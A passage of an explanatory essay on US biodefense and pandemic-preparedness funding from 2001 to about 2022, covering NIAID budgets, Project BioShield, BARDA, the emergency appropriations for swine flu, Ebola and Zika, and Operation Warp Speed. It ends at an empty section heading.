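Asteroid searching took almost forty years to reach a budget of $20 million a year. Research on defense against biological attacks grew much faster. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), spent $42 million on it in fiscal 2001 and $1,162 million in fiscal 2003. The increase followed the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, and a series of letters containing anthrax. A few specialists had been working on the danger before the attacks, some with foundation money.

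### A center and a foundation

D. A. Henderson, a former dean of the Johns Hopkins school of public health, founded a center there in 1998 to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. It was the first nongovernmental organization to do so, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Our History*. The center held two national symposiums on the medical response to bioterrorism and published papers in the medical journal *JAMA* on handling the diseases an attacker might use. When its staff left for the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center in 2003, the center had four full-time faculty members and 16 administrators, according to a news report that Encyclopedia.pub quotes.

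The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a biosecurity program in 2000 and spent $44.1 million on it over ten years. It supported the center in Pittsburgh and an Interpol program that trained police around the world. It also helped develop Ready.gov, the government's public guide to emergencies, and paid for a National Academies study of biological research that others could misuse. Other grants went toward filtering the air in large buildings and keeping companies from selling the DNA of dangerous viruses by mail order.

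According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), the foundation studied the field, chose a few people and organizations, and invited them to submit proposals. It did not lobby, but Olsiewski, who directed the program, thought its work was partly responsible for later government guidance on DNA sales.

Sloan's spending averaged $4.4 million a year, about a tenth of what NIAID spent on biodefense research in 2001. Private donors had rescued one of the main asteroid searches, but in biodefense they paid mostly for policy specialists, reports and training, and did not fund most of the research.

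Sloan closed the program in 2010. Olsiewski did not give a specific reason but said the foundation typically funds a subject for ten years. She saw no sign that a biological attack had become less likely since 2001. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left the field by 2013, although other donors entered it later.

### Dark Winter

On June 22 and 23, 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, for Dark Winter, an exercise in which they acted out the government's response to a smallpox attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had the idea, and experts from the Hopkins center and ANSER, a research organization, designed the exercise. A terrorism institute in Oklahoma City paid for it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*.

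Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. In a series of mock National Security Council meetings, they learned of a smallpox case in Oklahoma City and then of others in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Over about two simulated weeks, the disease infected 16,000 people in 25 states and reached 15 other countries, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002).

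The players in Dark Winter did not have enough vaccine to stop the outbreak. The actual national supply was 7 million to 12 million doses, and manufacturers would have needed at least two to three years to resume production. The shortage was real, but the outbreak's speed depended on inputs invented for the exercise. Officials could learn from Dark Winter which decisions they would face, but not how likely an attack was or how many people it would infect.

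Nunn told a House hearing that July that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency." Few people paid attention until September 11. Soon afterward, Vice President Dick Cheney watched videotapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, a magazine published by the university that the center later joined.

The center says Dark Winter was "highly influential" in the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. Cheney's attention makes this plausible. But according to the exercise's background notes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recently ordered 40 million doses, so Dark Winter could only have helped expand an effort already under way. Henderson's career is clearer evidence that the center mattered. In November 2001 he joined the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), where he directed its office for public health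 emergencies, according to his Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security profile.

### After the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 sickened 22 people and killed five of them, according to GAO's *Project BioShield* (2007). The following February, the Bush administration asked Congress for $4.3 billion for bioterrorism preparedness at HHS in fiscal 2003. The request included $1.7 billion for NIH, according to CIDRAP News' *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending* (2002).

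Congress gave NIH $1.75 billion for biodefense, slightly more than the President had requested. NIH planned to split it roughly equally among drug and vaccine development, basic and clinical research, and building secure laboratories, according to Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* (2002). Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, called it the largest single increase for any discipline, disease or institute in NIH's history. He added that the White House expected useful medical products in return (*A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines*).

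The figures below come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefense ($ millions) | Rest of NIAID ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 |
| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 2,695 |

The 2003 figure leaves out $371 million for buildings. With that money included, the biodefense budget grew about 37-fold in two years.

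Federal biodefense funding appears to have grown mainly because of the 2001 attacks. NIAID's biodefense budget rose by only $9 million in fiscal 2001, the last budget before the attacks, and by $975 million in fiscal 2003. Sloan credits its program with drawing so much attention to biological threats that federal biodefense funding rose by more than 2,000 percent from 2000 to 2010, but the specialists whom foundations supported probably had more influence on how the government used the money than on the amount.

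The increase also lasted. In 2006, five years after the letters, NIAID's biodefense budget was still at its peak, although it was no longer keeping up with inflation. One reason may be that another attack could come at any time, so the danger had no obvious end. The increase had also given more researchers an interest in keeping the money, since NIAID expected to support 887 biodefense research grants in 2005, up from 95 in 2001.

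### A promise to buy

Research grants could produce a promising vaccine, but a company still had to test it and learn to manufacture it in bulk. Few companies would do that for a disease that almost nobody catches. In his 2003 State of the Union address, President Bush proposed that the government promise to buy such products, and Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004.

Congress funded Project BioShield before it created the program. A spending law for the Department of Homeland Security had already set aside $5.593 billion for the program's purchases from fiscal 2004 to 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. By contrast, the year after it created the program, Congress ordered a larger asteroid survey and provided no money for it.

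A purchase began when Homeland Security determined that a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent posed a material threat to the nation. HHS then chose a countermeasure, and the President had to approve the purchase. HHS could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected the product to receive a license. The government paid the agreed price only after the product met its requirements and the company delivered it to the national stockpile. The law also allowed HHS to authorize the use of unlicensed products in an emergency.

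The contract protected a company from having no buyer for its product, but the company still bore the risk that the product would fail in development. Large drug companies mostly stayed away. Richard Burr, a former senator who helped write the law, recalled at a CSIS event that "Big pharma ran" because of bad experiences with the government. Gary Disbrow, then the official in charge of BioShield purchases, blamed fixed-price contracts that left the developer with all the risk (CSIS, *Twenty Years of Project BioShield*, 2024).

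Congress had provided ten years of money at once so that companies would not have to depend on annual budgets, but later Congresses could still take it back. By fiscal 2011 they had canceled or transferred $1.461 billion, more than a quarter of the fund. HHS had made this easier by committing only about $320 million a year, when Congress had expected $560 million. About two-thirds of the money removed went to developing the same kind of countermeasures, but companies had lost some of the certainty that the fund was supposed to give them.

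### The VaxGen contract

HHS awarded the first BioShield contract on November 4, 2004. VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, agreed to deliver 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, the first 25 million within two years, for $877.5 million.

The government had good reason to want a new vaccine because the licensed one, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster. NIAID wanted one that worked in three doses or fewer. It was already paying two companies, VaxGen and Avecia, to develop one, so that a single failure would not end the effort. But VaxGen had completed only the first stage of human trials when HHS signed the purchase contract, and NIAID officials told GAO that it was too early to buy.

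GAO collected three very different estimates of VaxGen's chance of success. Multiplying each by the contract price gives the payment the company could expect on average.

| Source of estimate | Chance of success | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| HHS official | 80–90% | $702–790 million |
| Industry experts, for a vaccine at that stage | 30% | $263 million |
| VaxGen official | 10–15% | $88–132 million |

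The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated the full cost of developing a vaccine at $500 million to $1.2 billion. NIAID was covering some of VaxGen's costs, but the two lower estimates help explain why an established company with safer products to sell might have refused the contract. VaxGen officials told GAO that they knew success was unlikely but were counting on HHS to be flexible about the deadline.

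The requirements then became harder to meet. In June 2005 the FDA issued draft guidance on using unlicensed products in an emergency. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30 percent of the way to a license, but it read the guidance as describing a product 85 to 90 percent of the way there. HHS also bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap, and the FDA told VaxGen that its new vaccine would be used only after those doses ran out.

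VaxGen also had trouble showing that its vaccine would remain stable in storage. It never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientific officer left at a critical time. NIAID said VaxGen had declined its offer to pay for outside experts, while VaxGen said NIAID had refused to fund the work that experts recommended. HHS extended the deadline by two years in May 2006, but the FDA blocked the next trial that November because of the stability problem, and HHS canceled the contract in December.

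The government lost little money. VaxGen kept about $1.5 million for security upgrades, and the remaining $877 million became available for other BioShield purchases. But HHS had lost two years on a contract worth more than a third of all BioShield awards, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007). The rule of paying only on delivery protected taxpayers, but it was one reason the contract didn't produce a vaccine. Another was the two-year deadline, which industry experts told GAO would have been nearly impossible for any company to meet.

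### Bird flu and the 2006 act

By the time HHS canceled the contract, Congress had already voted to change the system. The Senate passed the *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* on December 5, 2006, and the House passed it three days later (U.S. Congress, 2006). President Bush signed it on December 19.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)* connects the law to the flawed response to Hurricane Katrina and to fears of an influenza pandemic, two concerns from 2005 that had broadened the debate beyond terrorism. Late that year, with H5N1 bird flu spreading abroad, the administration asked for emergency money to stockpile drugs and vaccines and expand vaccine production. Congress provided most of it through emergency supplemental appropriations, so flu preparedness got its first large sums outside the regular budget. NIAID's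 biodefense research, by contrast, had a regular yearly appropriation.

The 2006 act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, or BARDA, within HHS. BARDA pays for the stage between a promising laboratory result and a finished product, which can include clinical trials and preparing for large-scale manufacturing. Many developers run out of money at this stage, which people in the industry call the "valley of death." The act also let HHS pay up to half the value of a BioShield contract before delivery, as the company met agreed milestones. Under that rule, HHS could have paid a company with a contract like VaxGen's nearly $439 million before it delivered any doses.

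This moved much of the risk from companies to taxpayers. Critics objected that the government would inevitably pay for products that failed, and that companies were better at judging which ones to develop. Disbrow, who became BARDA's director, called the act the biggest boost to BioShield's success. The FDA licensed the first product with BioShield support in 2012, and by 2024 Disbrow counted 22 approved products. That record favors the new approach, but it doesn't show how many of the 22 would have been finished under the old rules.

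BARDA had its own account for development, but Congress repeatedly financed it from the BioShield purchase fund. Congress also had to renew the act behind BARDA's authority. It did so in 2013 and 2019, but many of the act's provisions expired in September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025).

The stockpile was another continuing expense, because vaccines expire. HHS had to buy 29 million doses of BioThrax to keep at least 10 million on hand from 2006 to 2011. GAO warned in 2007 that more than $100 million worth could go to waste each year unless the military, which vaccinated its troops against anthrax, used the older doses first. HHS and the Defense Department later agreed to share their stocks.

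### Bioterrorism and natural outbreaks

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to NIH's director from 758 microbiologists. They argued that biodefense was drawing money and researchers away from work that mattered more for public health. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 scientists employed by NIH soon made similar criticisms.

The letter's authors had counted grants for research on common laboratory microbes that had no connection to biodefense. These fell from 490 in fiscal 1996–2000 to 289 from fiscal 2001 to January 2005, a drop of 41 percent. NIAID replied that the second period was eight months shorter. Correcting for this still leaves a large fall:

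490 ÷ 5 years = 98 grants a year

289 ÷ 4⅓ years ≈ 67 grants a year, or 32 percent fewer

NIAID's stronger objection was that the count covered only four of the review panels that handled such work, which numbered 30 by 2004. NIAID's own figures show 3,242 research grants outside biodefense in 2001, 3,478 in 2003 and about 3,280 in 2005. These totals do not support the claim of deep cuts across NIAID, though particular kinds of basic research may still have suffered.

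NIAID also argued that without biodefense, NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003, because the administration would have given the money to another department. This is plausible, since the money was a response to the attacks. Much of the research also had wider uses. NIAID's list of priority diseases included influenza, SARS and drug-resistant tuberculosis, and its spending on tuberculosis research doubled between 2000 and 2004, partly with biodefense money. Sell and Watson (2013) later found that 88 percent of the proposed civilian biodefense budget for fiscal 2014 was for programs that also had other goals. But that figure includes a program's whole budget even if only a small part of it helps with natural disease.

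The reply is weaker for purchases. By May 2011, BioShield had committed about $1.17 billion to anthrax, $938 million to smallpox, $414 million to botulinum toxin and $40 million to radiation. None of it went to influenza or a newly emerging disease, because the law limited the fund to the kinds of agents that terrorists might use. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that efforts to prevent attacks had received less than 2 percent of federal funding related to biological weapons since fiscal 2001.

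BARDA could work on natural outbreaks as well as attacks, but it never had a dependable budget for new diseases. Twenty years after the 2006 act, Reiling (2026), of the Global Health Technologies Coalition, reported that this work still relied mainly on emergency supplemental funding that Congress passed after an outbreak began.

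## 2009 to 2019: swine flu, Ebola and Zika bring money that does not stay

Most federal spending on pandemic flu was already emergency money when a new strain appeared in the spring of 2009. The table shows the sums HHS received, from the Congressional Research Service's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*.

| Fiscal year | HHS pandemic flu funding ($ millions) | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 50 | Regular |
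| 2005 | 99 | Regular |
| 2006 | 5,590 | Emergency, for bird flu |
| 2007 | 138 | Regular |
| 2008 | 299 | Regular |
| 2009 | 815 | Regular |
| 2009 | 6,391 | Emergency, for swine flu |
| 2010 (request) | 584 | Regular |

About 90 percent of the $13.4 billion for 2004 through 2009 was emergency money. The drop after 2006 was less severe than it looks, because Congress let HHS keep the bird flu money until it was spent. The regular budget had also begun to recover before swine flu appeared. The bird flu money did some lasting good. The Congressional Research Service judged that the plans officials had made since about 2004 generally streamlined the response in 2009.

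### Swine flu

Officials believe the swine flu outbreak began in Mexico in March 2009 or earlier. Scientists first identified the virus in California in April, and HHS declared a public health emergency on April 26. The declaration allowed HHS to use the Public Health Emergency Fund, but the fund was empty.

By early June the House had approved about $2 billion and the Senate $1.5 billion. The Obama administration then asked for another $2 billion and permission to take money from existing programs, including up to $2.9 billion from Project BioShield. Public health groups objected to paying for one kind of preparedness by cutting another. Congress took nothing from BioShield and gave HHS $7.65 billion in new money, more than three times what either chamber had first proposed, according to CIDRAP's *Congress approves $7.65 billion for pandemic flu response* (2009). The money was part of a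 $106 billion bill that mostly funded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. President Obama signed it in late June, about two months after the first American cases.

HHS got $1.85 billion immediately. It could use the other $5.8 billion only after the President explained in writing what the money was for. By September, Obama had asked for $4.54 billion of that. This arrangement suited an outbreak of unknown severity, because the government could expand its response without another vote. But the money could not speed up the vaccine. Deliveries fell short of predictions, and critics charged that most people in the priority groups would have to wait until after infections had peaked.

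The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave state and local health departments $1.4 billion, according to its *Public Health Emergency Response (PHER) Grant (2009-2010) for H1N1 Influenza Pandemic*. That was well over a year's worth of their regular federal preparedness money. But the grant was one-time, and by 2012 the departments were again relying on a shrinking regular budget.

### Ebola

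Health workers identified the first cases of the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014. By the summer there were as many as a thousand new cases a week. US agencies spent more than $770 million from their existing budgets before any emergency money arrived, according to *The U.S. Response to Ebola*, by the health policy research organization KFF.

Obama did not ask Congress for emergency money until November 5. He requested $6.18 billion, including a $1.54 billion contingency fund, according to the White House's *Emergency Funding Request to Enhance the U.S. Government's Response to Ebola* (2014). Congress provided $5.4 billion in its annual spending law on December 16. About 69 percent of the money was for work abroad, 21 percent for preparations in the United States and 10 percent for research.

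Congress gave agencies much longer than usual to use this money, and only about a fifth of it expired within two years. CDC received $597 million to help other countries set up public health institutes and detect outbreaks, as part of a planned five-year effort. CDC's money for this preparedness work would expire on September 30, 2019, and the law did not require Congress to continue the work in the regular budget.

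Some of the unspent money went to the next emergency. KFF reported that in April 2016 the Obama administration found $589 million in older appropriations, including Ebola funds, that it could use against Zika. Two years later the Trump administration proposed canceling $252 million, less than 5 percent of the original $5.4 billion. *The Atlantic*, quoted in KFF's *Trump Administration Requests Rescission Of $252M In 2015 Ebola Funds*, described it as the remainder. The proposal went to Congress on May 8, 2018, the day the World Health Organization announced a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to BioCentury's *Trump withdraws proposal to rescind Ebola funds* (2018). The administration withdrew the proposal four weeks later.

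Leftover Ebola money had thus become an unofficial reserve in place of the empty Public Health Emergency Fund. It was a poor substitute because nobody had planned its size, and a budget office looking for savings could easily mistake it for waste.

### Zika

In May 2015, Brazil confirmed that Zika was spreading there. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe birth defects when pregnant women catch it. On February 22, 2016, President Obama asked Congress for $1.89 billion to respond to Zika.

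The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported in May that Republicans called the Zika request padded, citing $246 million for Puerto Rico's Medicaid program, while Democrats accused them of stalling. Most of the money spent by then had come from the Ebola package. That kept the response going but probably made the request seem less urgent.

The House and Senate passed different bills on May 18 and 19. The House approved a compromise in June, but it stalled in the Senate and the administration opposed it, according to KFF's *The Status of Funding for Zika*. One point of dispute was a restriction that would have kept money from Planned Parenthood's partners in Puerto Rico. By September 1 the virus was spreading locally in Florida, Puerto Rico and two other US territories (Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* (2016)). On September 29, after most of the summer mosquito season had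 passed, Obama signed a law providing $1.1 billion, the same total the Senate had approved in May.

| | Swine flu | Ebola | Zika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak identified | April 2009 | March 2014 | May 2015 |
| Main request | June 2009 | November 5, 2014 | February 22, 2016 |
| Law signed | Late June 2009 | December 16, 2014 | September 29, 2016 |
| Time from request to law | Less than a month | 41 days | 220 days |
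| Amount provided | $7.65 billion | $5.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

The longest delay in Ebola funding came before the request to Congress, while the longest Zika delay came after it, so a faster Congress would have solved only part of the problem. Swine flu money came quickly, perhaps because the disease was already spreading across the United States and a large spending bill was about to pass.

### State health departments and hospitals

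The regular budget for readiness shrank throughout these years. CDC pays state and local health departments to plan for emergencies and to employ people who can respond to them. A separate HHS program helps hospitals prepare for a sudden rush of patients. The figures are from Trust for America's Health's *Ready or Not* (2019).

| Regular program | Earlier level | Fiscal 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
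| State and local preparedness | $940 million (2002) | $675 million | –28% |
| Health care preparedness | $515 million (2004) | $265 million | –49% |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. After adjustment, state and local funding in fiscal 2020 was nearly 50 percent below its 2002 level, according to *New Report Shows Uneven COVID-19 Response Was Years in the Making*.

None of the three emergencies reversed the decline. In *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System*, McKillop and Ilakkuvan (2019) found that funding for state and local preparedness rose by $10 million in fiscal 2018 and $5 million in 2019. Three years after the $1.1 billion Zika law, the regular program's annual budget was only $15 million higher. CDC's total budget rose by more than $1 billion in 2018, but $480 million of that was a one-time sum for laboratory buildings and about $350 million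 was for the opioid epidemic.

Emergency grants are a poor replacement for this money because readiness depends largely on trained people. A health department can buy masks with a one-year grant, but it can't easily offer an epidemiologist a permanent job. After the bird flu scare of 2005, CDC added to states' duties by requiring them to plan for pandemic flu as well as bioterrorism, but Congress did not provide stable funding for routine public health work, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*.

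The hospital program is the only federal source of money for preparing the health care system, yet its funding was still insecure years later. In 2025 the White House called the program wasteful, and HHS released most of that year's money almost three months late (Healthbeat, *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful*, 2025).

### Why research money held up better

Federal spending on developing and stockpiling medical countermeasures stayed fairly steady over the same period. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) reported that NIH spent more on prevention research in 2019 than in 2008, while CDC's preparedness funding fell. The NIH figure covers far more than pandemics, so it is only rough evidence of pandemic funding.

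Research can also produce results that last after the money runs out, while a health department that loses its trained staff keeps much less of what it paid for. BARDA, which pays for late-stage development, received $157 million of the Ebola package. It went on to support an Ebola vaccine that regulators approved in 2019 and two antibody treatments approved in 2020.

Even when funding was steady, it may not have been enough. *Why BARDA Deserves More Funding* (2022), a policy brief, argues that boom-and-bust funding is one reason the United States lacks a mature biosecurity industry. Companies need years of reliable orders to build expertise, and a later emergency appropriation can't make up for those years. This is consistent with large drug companies' reluctance to work with BioShield, although the brief does not measure how much unstable funding weakened the industry.

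Each year, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security tried to add up this spending. In *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, Watson and Watson (2017) estimated it at $12.9 billion for fiscal 2017, almost $800 million less than the year before. Neither Congress nor the White House budget office kept an official total, and the relevant programs were hard to identify in agency budgets.

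The $12.9 billion covers much more than pandemics. About 10 percent, or $1.3 billion, was specifically for pandemic flu and emerging diseases, and twice as much was for nuclear and radiological threats. More than half was for programs that served several purposes, such as strengthening hospitals. The series originally counted only civilian biodefense, which came to $5.5 billion for fiscal 2013, but later included other dangers, bringing the proposed total for 2015 to $12.5 billion. The difference between those two numbers reflects the wider scope rather than a boom in spending. Money can also move from one purpose to another while the total stays fairly stable, so the separate figures for states and hospitals are better evidence of a decline in readiness.

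### PREDICT and the search for animal viruses

In 2009 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) started PREDICT, a program that looked for dangerous viruses in animals before they could infect people. The University of California, Davis, led it. Field teams caught, sampled and released bats, rodents and primates, and laboratories searched the samples for genetic material from known families of viruses. Over ten years the program cost about $200 million, collected more than 140,000 samples and found about 1,000 new viruses, including a species of Ebola virus in bats in Sierra Leone. It also trained thousands of people and strengthened about 60 laboratories in Africa and Asia.

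USAID let PREDICT end in September 2019, which officials said was the planned end of its second five-year term. A year later, USAID announced a $100 million successor that focused more than PREDICT had on keeping known animal viruses from reaching people. PREDICT's supporters thought closing it was a serious mistake because experienced teams would break up during the gap. The program did have an end date, but governments usually have a replacement ready when they consider the work permanent.

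Scientists disagreed about whether the search could work. Some of PREDICT's leaders had proposed a much larger project to catalog an estimated 1.7 million unknown viruses in mammals and birds. It was supposed to go far faster than PREDICT, which at about 100 viruses a year would have needed 17,000 years. In *Nature* in 2018, Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that nobody could tell from a catalog, however quickly it was compiled, which virus would cause a pandemic, and that the money would do more good if it paid for monitoring people who live and work close to animals. PREDICT's defenders could reply that it had done some of this monitoring too, and that its laboratories were useful whether or not its predictions were.

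The other dispute was about safety. Collecting samples brings people into contact with infected animals, and laboratories can have accidents. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, later warned that if researchers showed a particular virus could cause a pandemic and published its genome, anyone able to assemble a virus from synthetic DNA could make it. This objection applies more to testing how well viruses infect human cells than to finding them, which was most of PREDICT's work. It applied more directly to DEEP VZN, a $125 million program that USAID began in 2021 and shut down in 2023. After COVID-19 appeared, critics also questioned PREDICT's work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

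### What donors did between emergencies

The largest private effort of the decade was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). Scientists had possible Ebola vaccines before 2014, but no company had reason to pay for large human trials, so none was ready when the outbreak began. CEPI was set up to take vaccines for such diseases through early trials and stockpile small amounts for testing in an outbreak. It started in January 2017 with about $460 million. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, each pledged $100 million, and most of the rest came from Norway, Japan and Germany. Its first targets were Lassa fever, Nipah virus and the coronavirus that causes MERS.

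CEPI shows that donors can persuade governments to share the cost of preparation. The donors pledged 43 percent of the initial money, enough to make the project credible but not enough to run it alone. But the United States was not a founding funder, so CEPI did nothing to steady the American preparedness budget.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, began making biosecurity grants in about 2015, after the Sloan Foundation and others had left the field. In 2017 it gave the Johns Hopkins center $16 million over three years. Like Sloan, it paid mostly for specialists and policy work. Other foundations supported the people who tracked the budget. The Robert Wood Johnson and Kellogg foundations, for example, paid for McKillop and Ilakkuvan's report. Trust for America's Health, which published the report, also lobbied for more money,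 but the report's figures came from CDC's own operating plans.

Private donors also paid for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel. Its chairmen were Joe Lieberman, a former Democratic senator, and Tom Ridge, a Republican who had been the first secretary of homeland security. In October 2015 the panel published 33 recommendations. Congress adopted one of the main ones in December 2016 by ordering the administration to write a national biodefense strategy. The Trump administration published the strategy in September 2018.

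The commission also wanted the vice president to lead biodefense and the government to adopt a single biodefense budget, but neither happened. The administration put a committee in charge, chaired by the health secretary, who had no power over other departments' budgets. Watson and Watson had asked for a dedicated leader in the White House, but in May 2018 the administration broke up the National Security Council office that handled global health security and moved its staff to other teams.

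Proposals that required regular money did worst. Two bills in the 2017–2018 Congress would have put money into the Public Health Emergency Fund, but neither advanced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security*. The main exception was CDC's rapid response reserve fund. Conron, writing for the Global Health Technologies Coalition, called it "a key win" for advocates, but its first $50 million was less than 5 percent of the Zika appropriation. McKillop and Ilakkuvan warned that most major outbreaks would cost far more, especially if the government needed to buy vaccines or drugs.

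Advocates still had to make their case for ordinary funding each year. As the administration prepared its fiscal 2020 request, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, joined more than 60 organizations and experts in asking the health secretary for robust funding. Congress gave state and local preparedness $675 million that fiscal year, the same as the year before.

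## 2020 to 2026: the COVID-19 surge and the retreat

On February 24, 2020, the Trump administration asked Congress for $2.5 billion to fight a new coronavirus. Eleven days later the President signed a law providing $8.3 billion, more than Congress had spent on swine flu. By comparison, emergency money for Zika had taken 220 days. Five more relief laws followed within about a year, and the six totaled roughly $4.6 trillion. Most of that money replaced lost incomes and kept businesses, hospitals and state governments going, so the total reflects the pandemic's damage far more than investment in preparedness.

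### How Operation Warp Speed bought vaccines

In May 2020 HHS and the Defense Department started Operation Warp Speed to deliver a COVID-19 vaccine within months. It backed several technologies at once, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Pandemic Readiness Requires Bold Federal Financing for Vaccines* describes. Moderna and Pfizer used mRNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus to deliver the instructions, and Novavax and Sanofi made the protein itself.

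Suppose that each of the six vaccines had a 30 percent chance of success, the figure industry experts had given GAO for VaxGen's anthrax vaccine. The chance that at least one would work is then:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88 percent

The real advantage was smaller, because this formula holds only if the six would succeed or fail independently. All of them targeted the spike protein on the virus's surface, so they could all have failed if that was the wrong target.

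The government paid companies in installments during development and promised to buy the vaccines in bulk. Companies could therefore start mass production before their trials were finished, at the taxpayer's risk. Pfizer, however, took no federal money for development. In July 2020 it agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators allowed their use. That was close to the bargain VaxGen had accepted in 2004. It worked for Pfizer because the company was large enough to absorb a failure and could expect to sell its vaccine worldwide.

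The FDA authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Federation of American Scientists puts the program's cost at more than $12 billion.

The speed depended on research already finished. After the MERS coronavirus appeared in 2012, scientists at NIAID and several universities learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which makes the protein a better target for antibodies. Moderna, Pfizer, Janssen and Novavax all used that discovery. The Defense Department had supported Moderna's mRNA work since 2013, and BARDA had paid for the company's experimental Zika vaccine.

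In a 2023 *BMJ* paper, Hussain Lalani and colleagues added up federal spending on the mRNA vaccines. Most of the $31.9 billion total bought doses, and $337 million, about 1 percent, went to research before the pandemic. Preparation looks like a great bargain only in hindsight, because the count covers a technology that succeeded and leaves out what the government spent on other vaccines that nobody has needed.

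### The $65 billion plan

In spring 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $30 billion over four years to prevent another pandemic. That September it published a larger plan, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, which would cost about $65 billion over seven to ten years. The largest share was for vaccines. The plan called for the ability to design, test and authorize a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and to have enough for every American a month later. The President's science adviser, Eric Lander, compared the effort to the Apollo program.

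The administration wanted the first $15 billion to $20 billion to be mandatory funding, which Congress provides for several years outside the annual spending bills, so BARDA would not have had to compete for it each year with other health programs. Democrats planned to include the money in the Build Back Better bill, which could pass the Senate without Republican votes.

Republicans opposed the whole bill, so Democratic leaders needed the vote of every senator in their party. To win over the members who thought it too expensive, they cut it from $3.5 trillion to about half that. Programs then competed for what remained. Hardly anyone would have noticed a missing vaccine program, compared with the millions of voters who would have noticed losing a child tax credit or a health insurance subsidy. Congress had also passed a $1.9 trillion relief law in March, and it was easy to argue that agencies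 should spend that money first. The version the House passed in November had only a few billion dollars for pandemic preparedness, along with a larger sum for health departments.

The Senate never voted on the bill. In December Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, said he could not support it, citing inflation and the national debt. He did not specifically object to preparing for pandemics. In August 2022 Congress passed a narrower law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which covered climate, drug prices and health insurance but left out the pandemic plan.

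Even money for the current pandemic was hard to get through Congress. In March 2022 House leaders removed $15.6 billion for COVID-19 from a spending bill. Republicans had insisted on paying for it with cuts elsewhere, and some Democrats rebelled when the cuts fell on aid promised to their states. President Biden's budget for fiscal 2023 again asked for guaranteed preparedness money, including nearly $40 billion for BARDA's parent office in HHS, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). Congress provided neither this money nor the smaller amounts requested in the next two budgets.

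The economic case was not the obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists published one version of it, for a $10 billion vaccine fund. It assumed a 50 percent chance of another $16 trillion pandemic within 25 years, and that the fund would produce vaccines against 31 of the next 45 epidemics:

0.5 × $16 trillion × 31/45 ≈ $5.5 trillion saved

That estimate is much too generous, because it assumes that a vaccine would prevent all of a pandemic's cost and that a disease able to cause one would be as easy to anticipate as the others. But a legislator could discount it heavily and still find the fund worthwhile, since averting just 1 percent of the expected $8 trillion loss would save $80 billion, eight times what the fund would cost.

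### A donor's campaign

The privately funded group Guarding Against Pandemics had lobbied for the plan. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, ran the group, and most of its money came from his brother Sam, who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sam also financed a political committee, Protect Our Future. In spring 2022 it spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a Democrat who campaigned on pandemic preparedness, but he lost his Oregon primary badly.

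FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The campaign lost its main donor, but that does not explain the plan's defeat, because Manchin had ended Build Back Better's chances eleven months before FTX collapsed. The campaign had money and access but lacked a large group of voters or companies that would punish Congress for saying no, and the Oregon result suggests that advertising could not create one quickly.

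In December 2022, Congress passed a law creating a permanent White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Members were more willing to approve a new structure than regular funding, as they had been with the recommendations of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense a few years earlier.

### The 2006 act lapses

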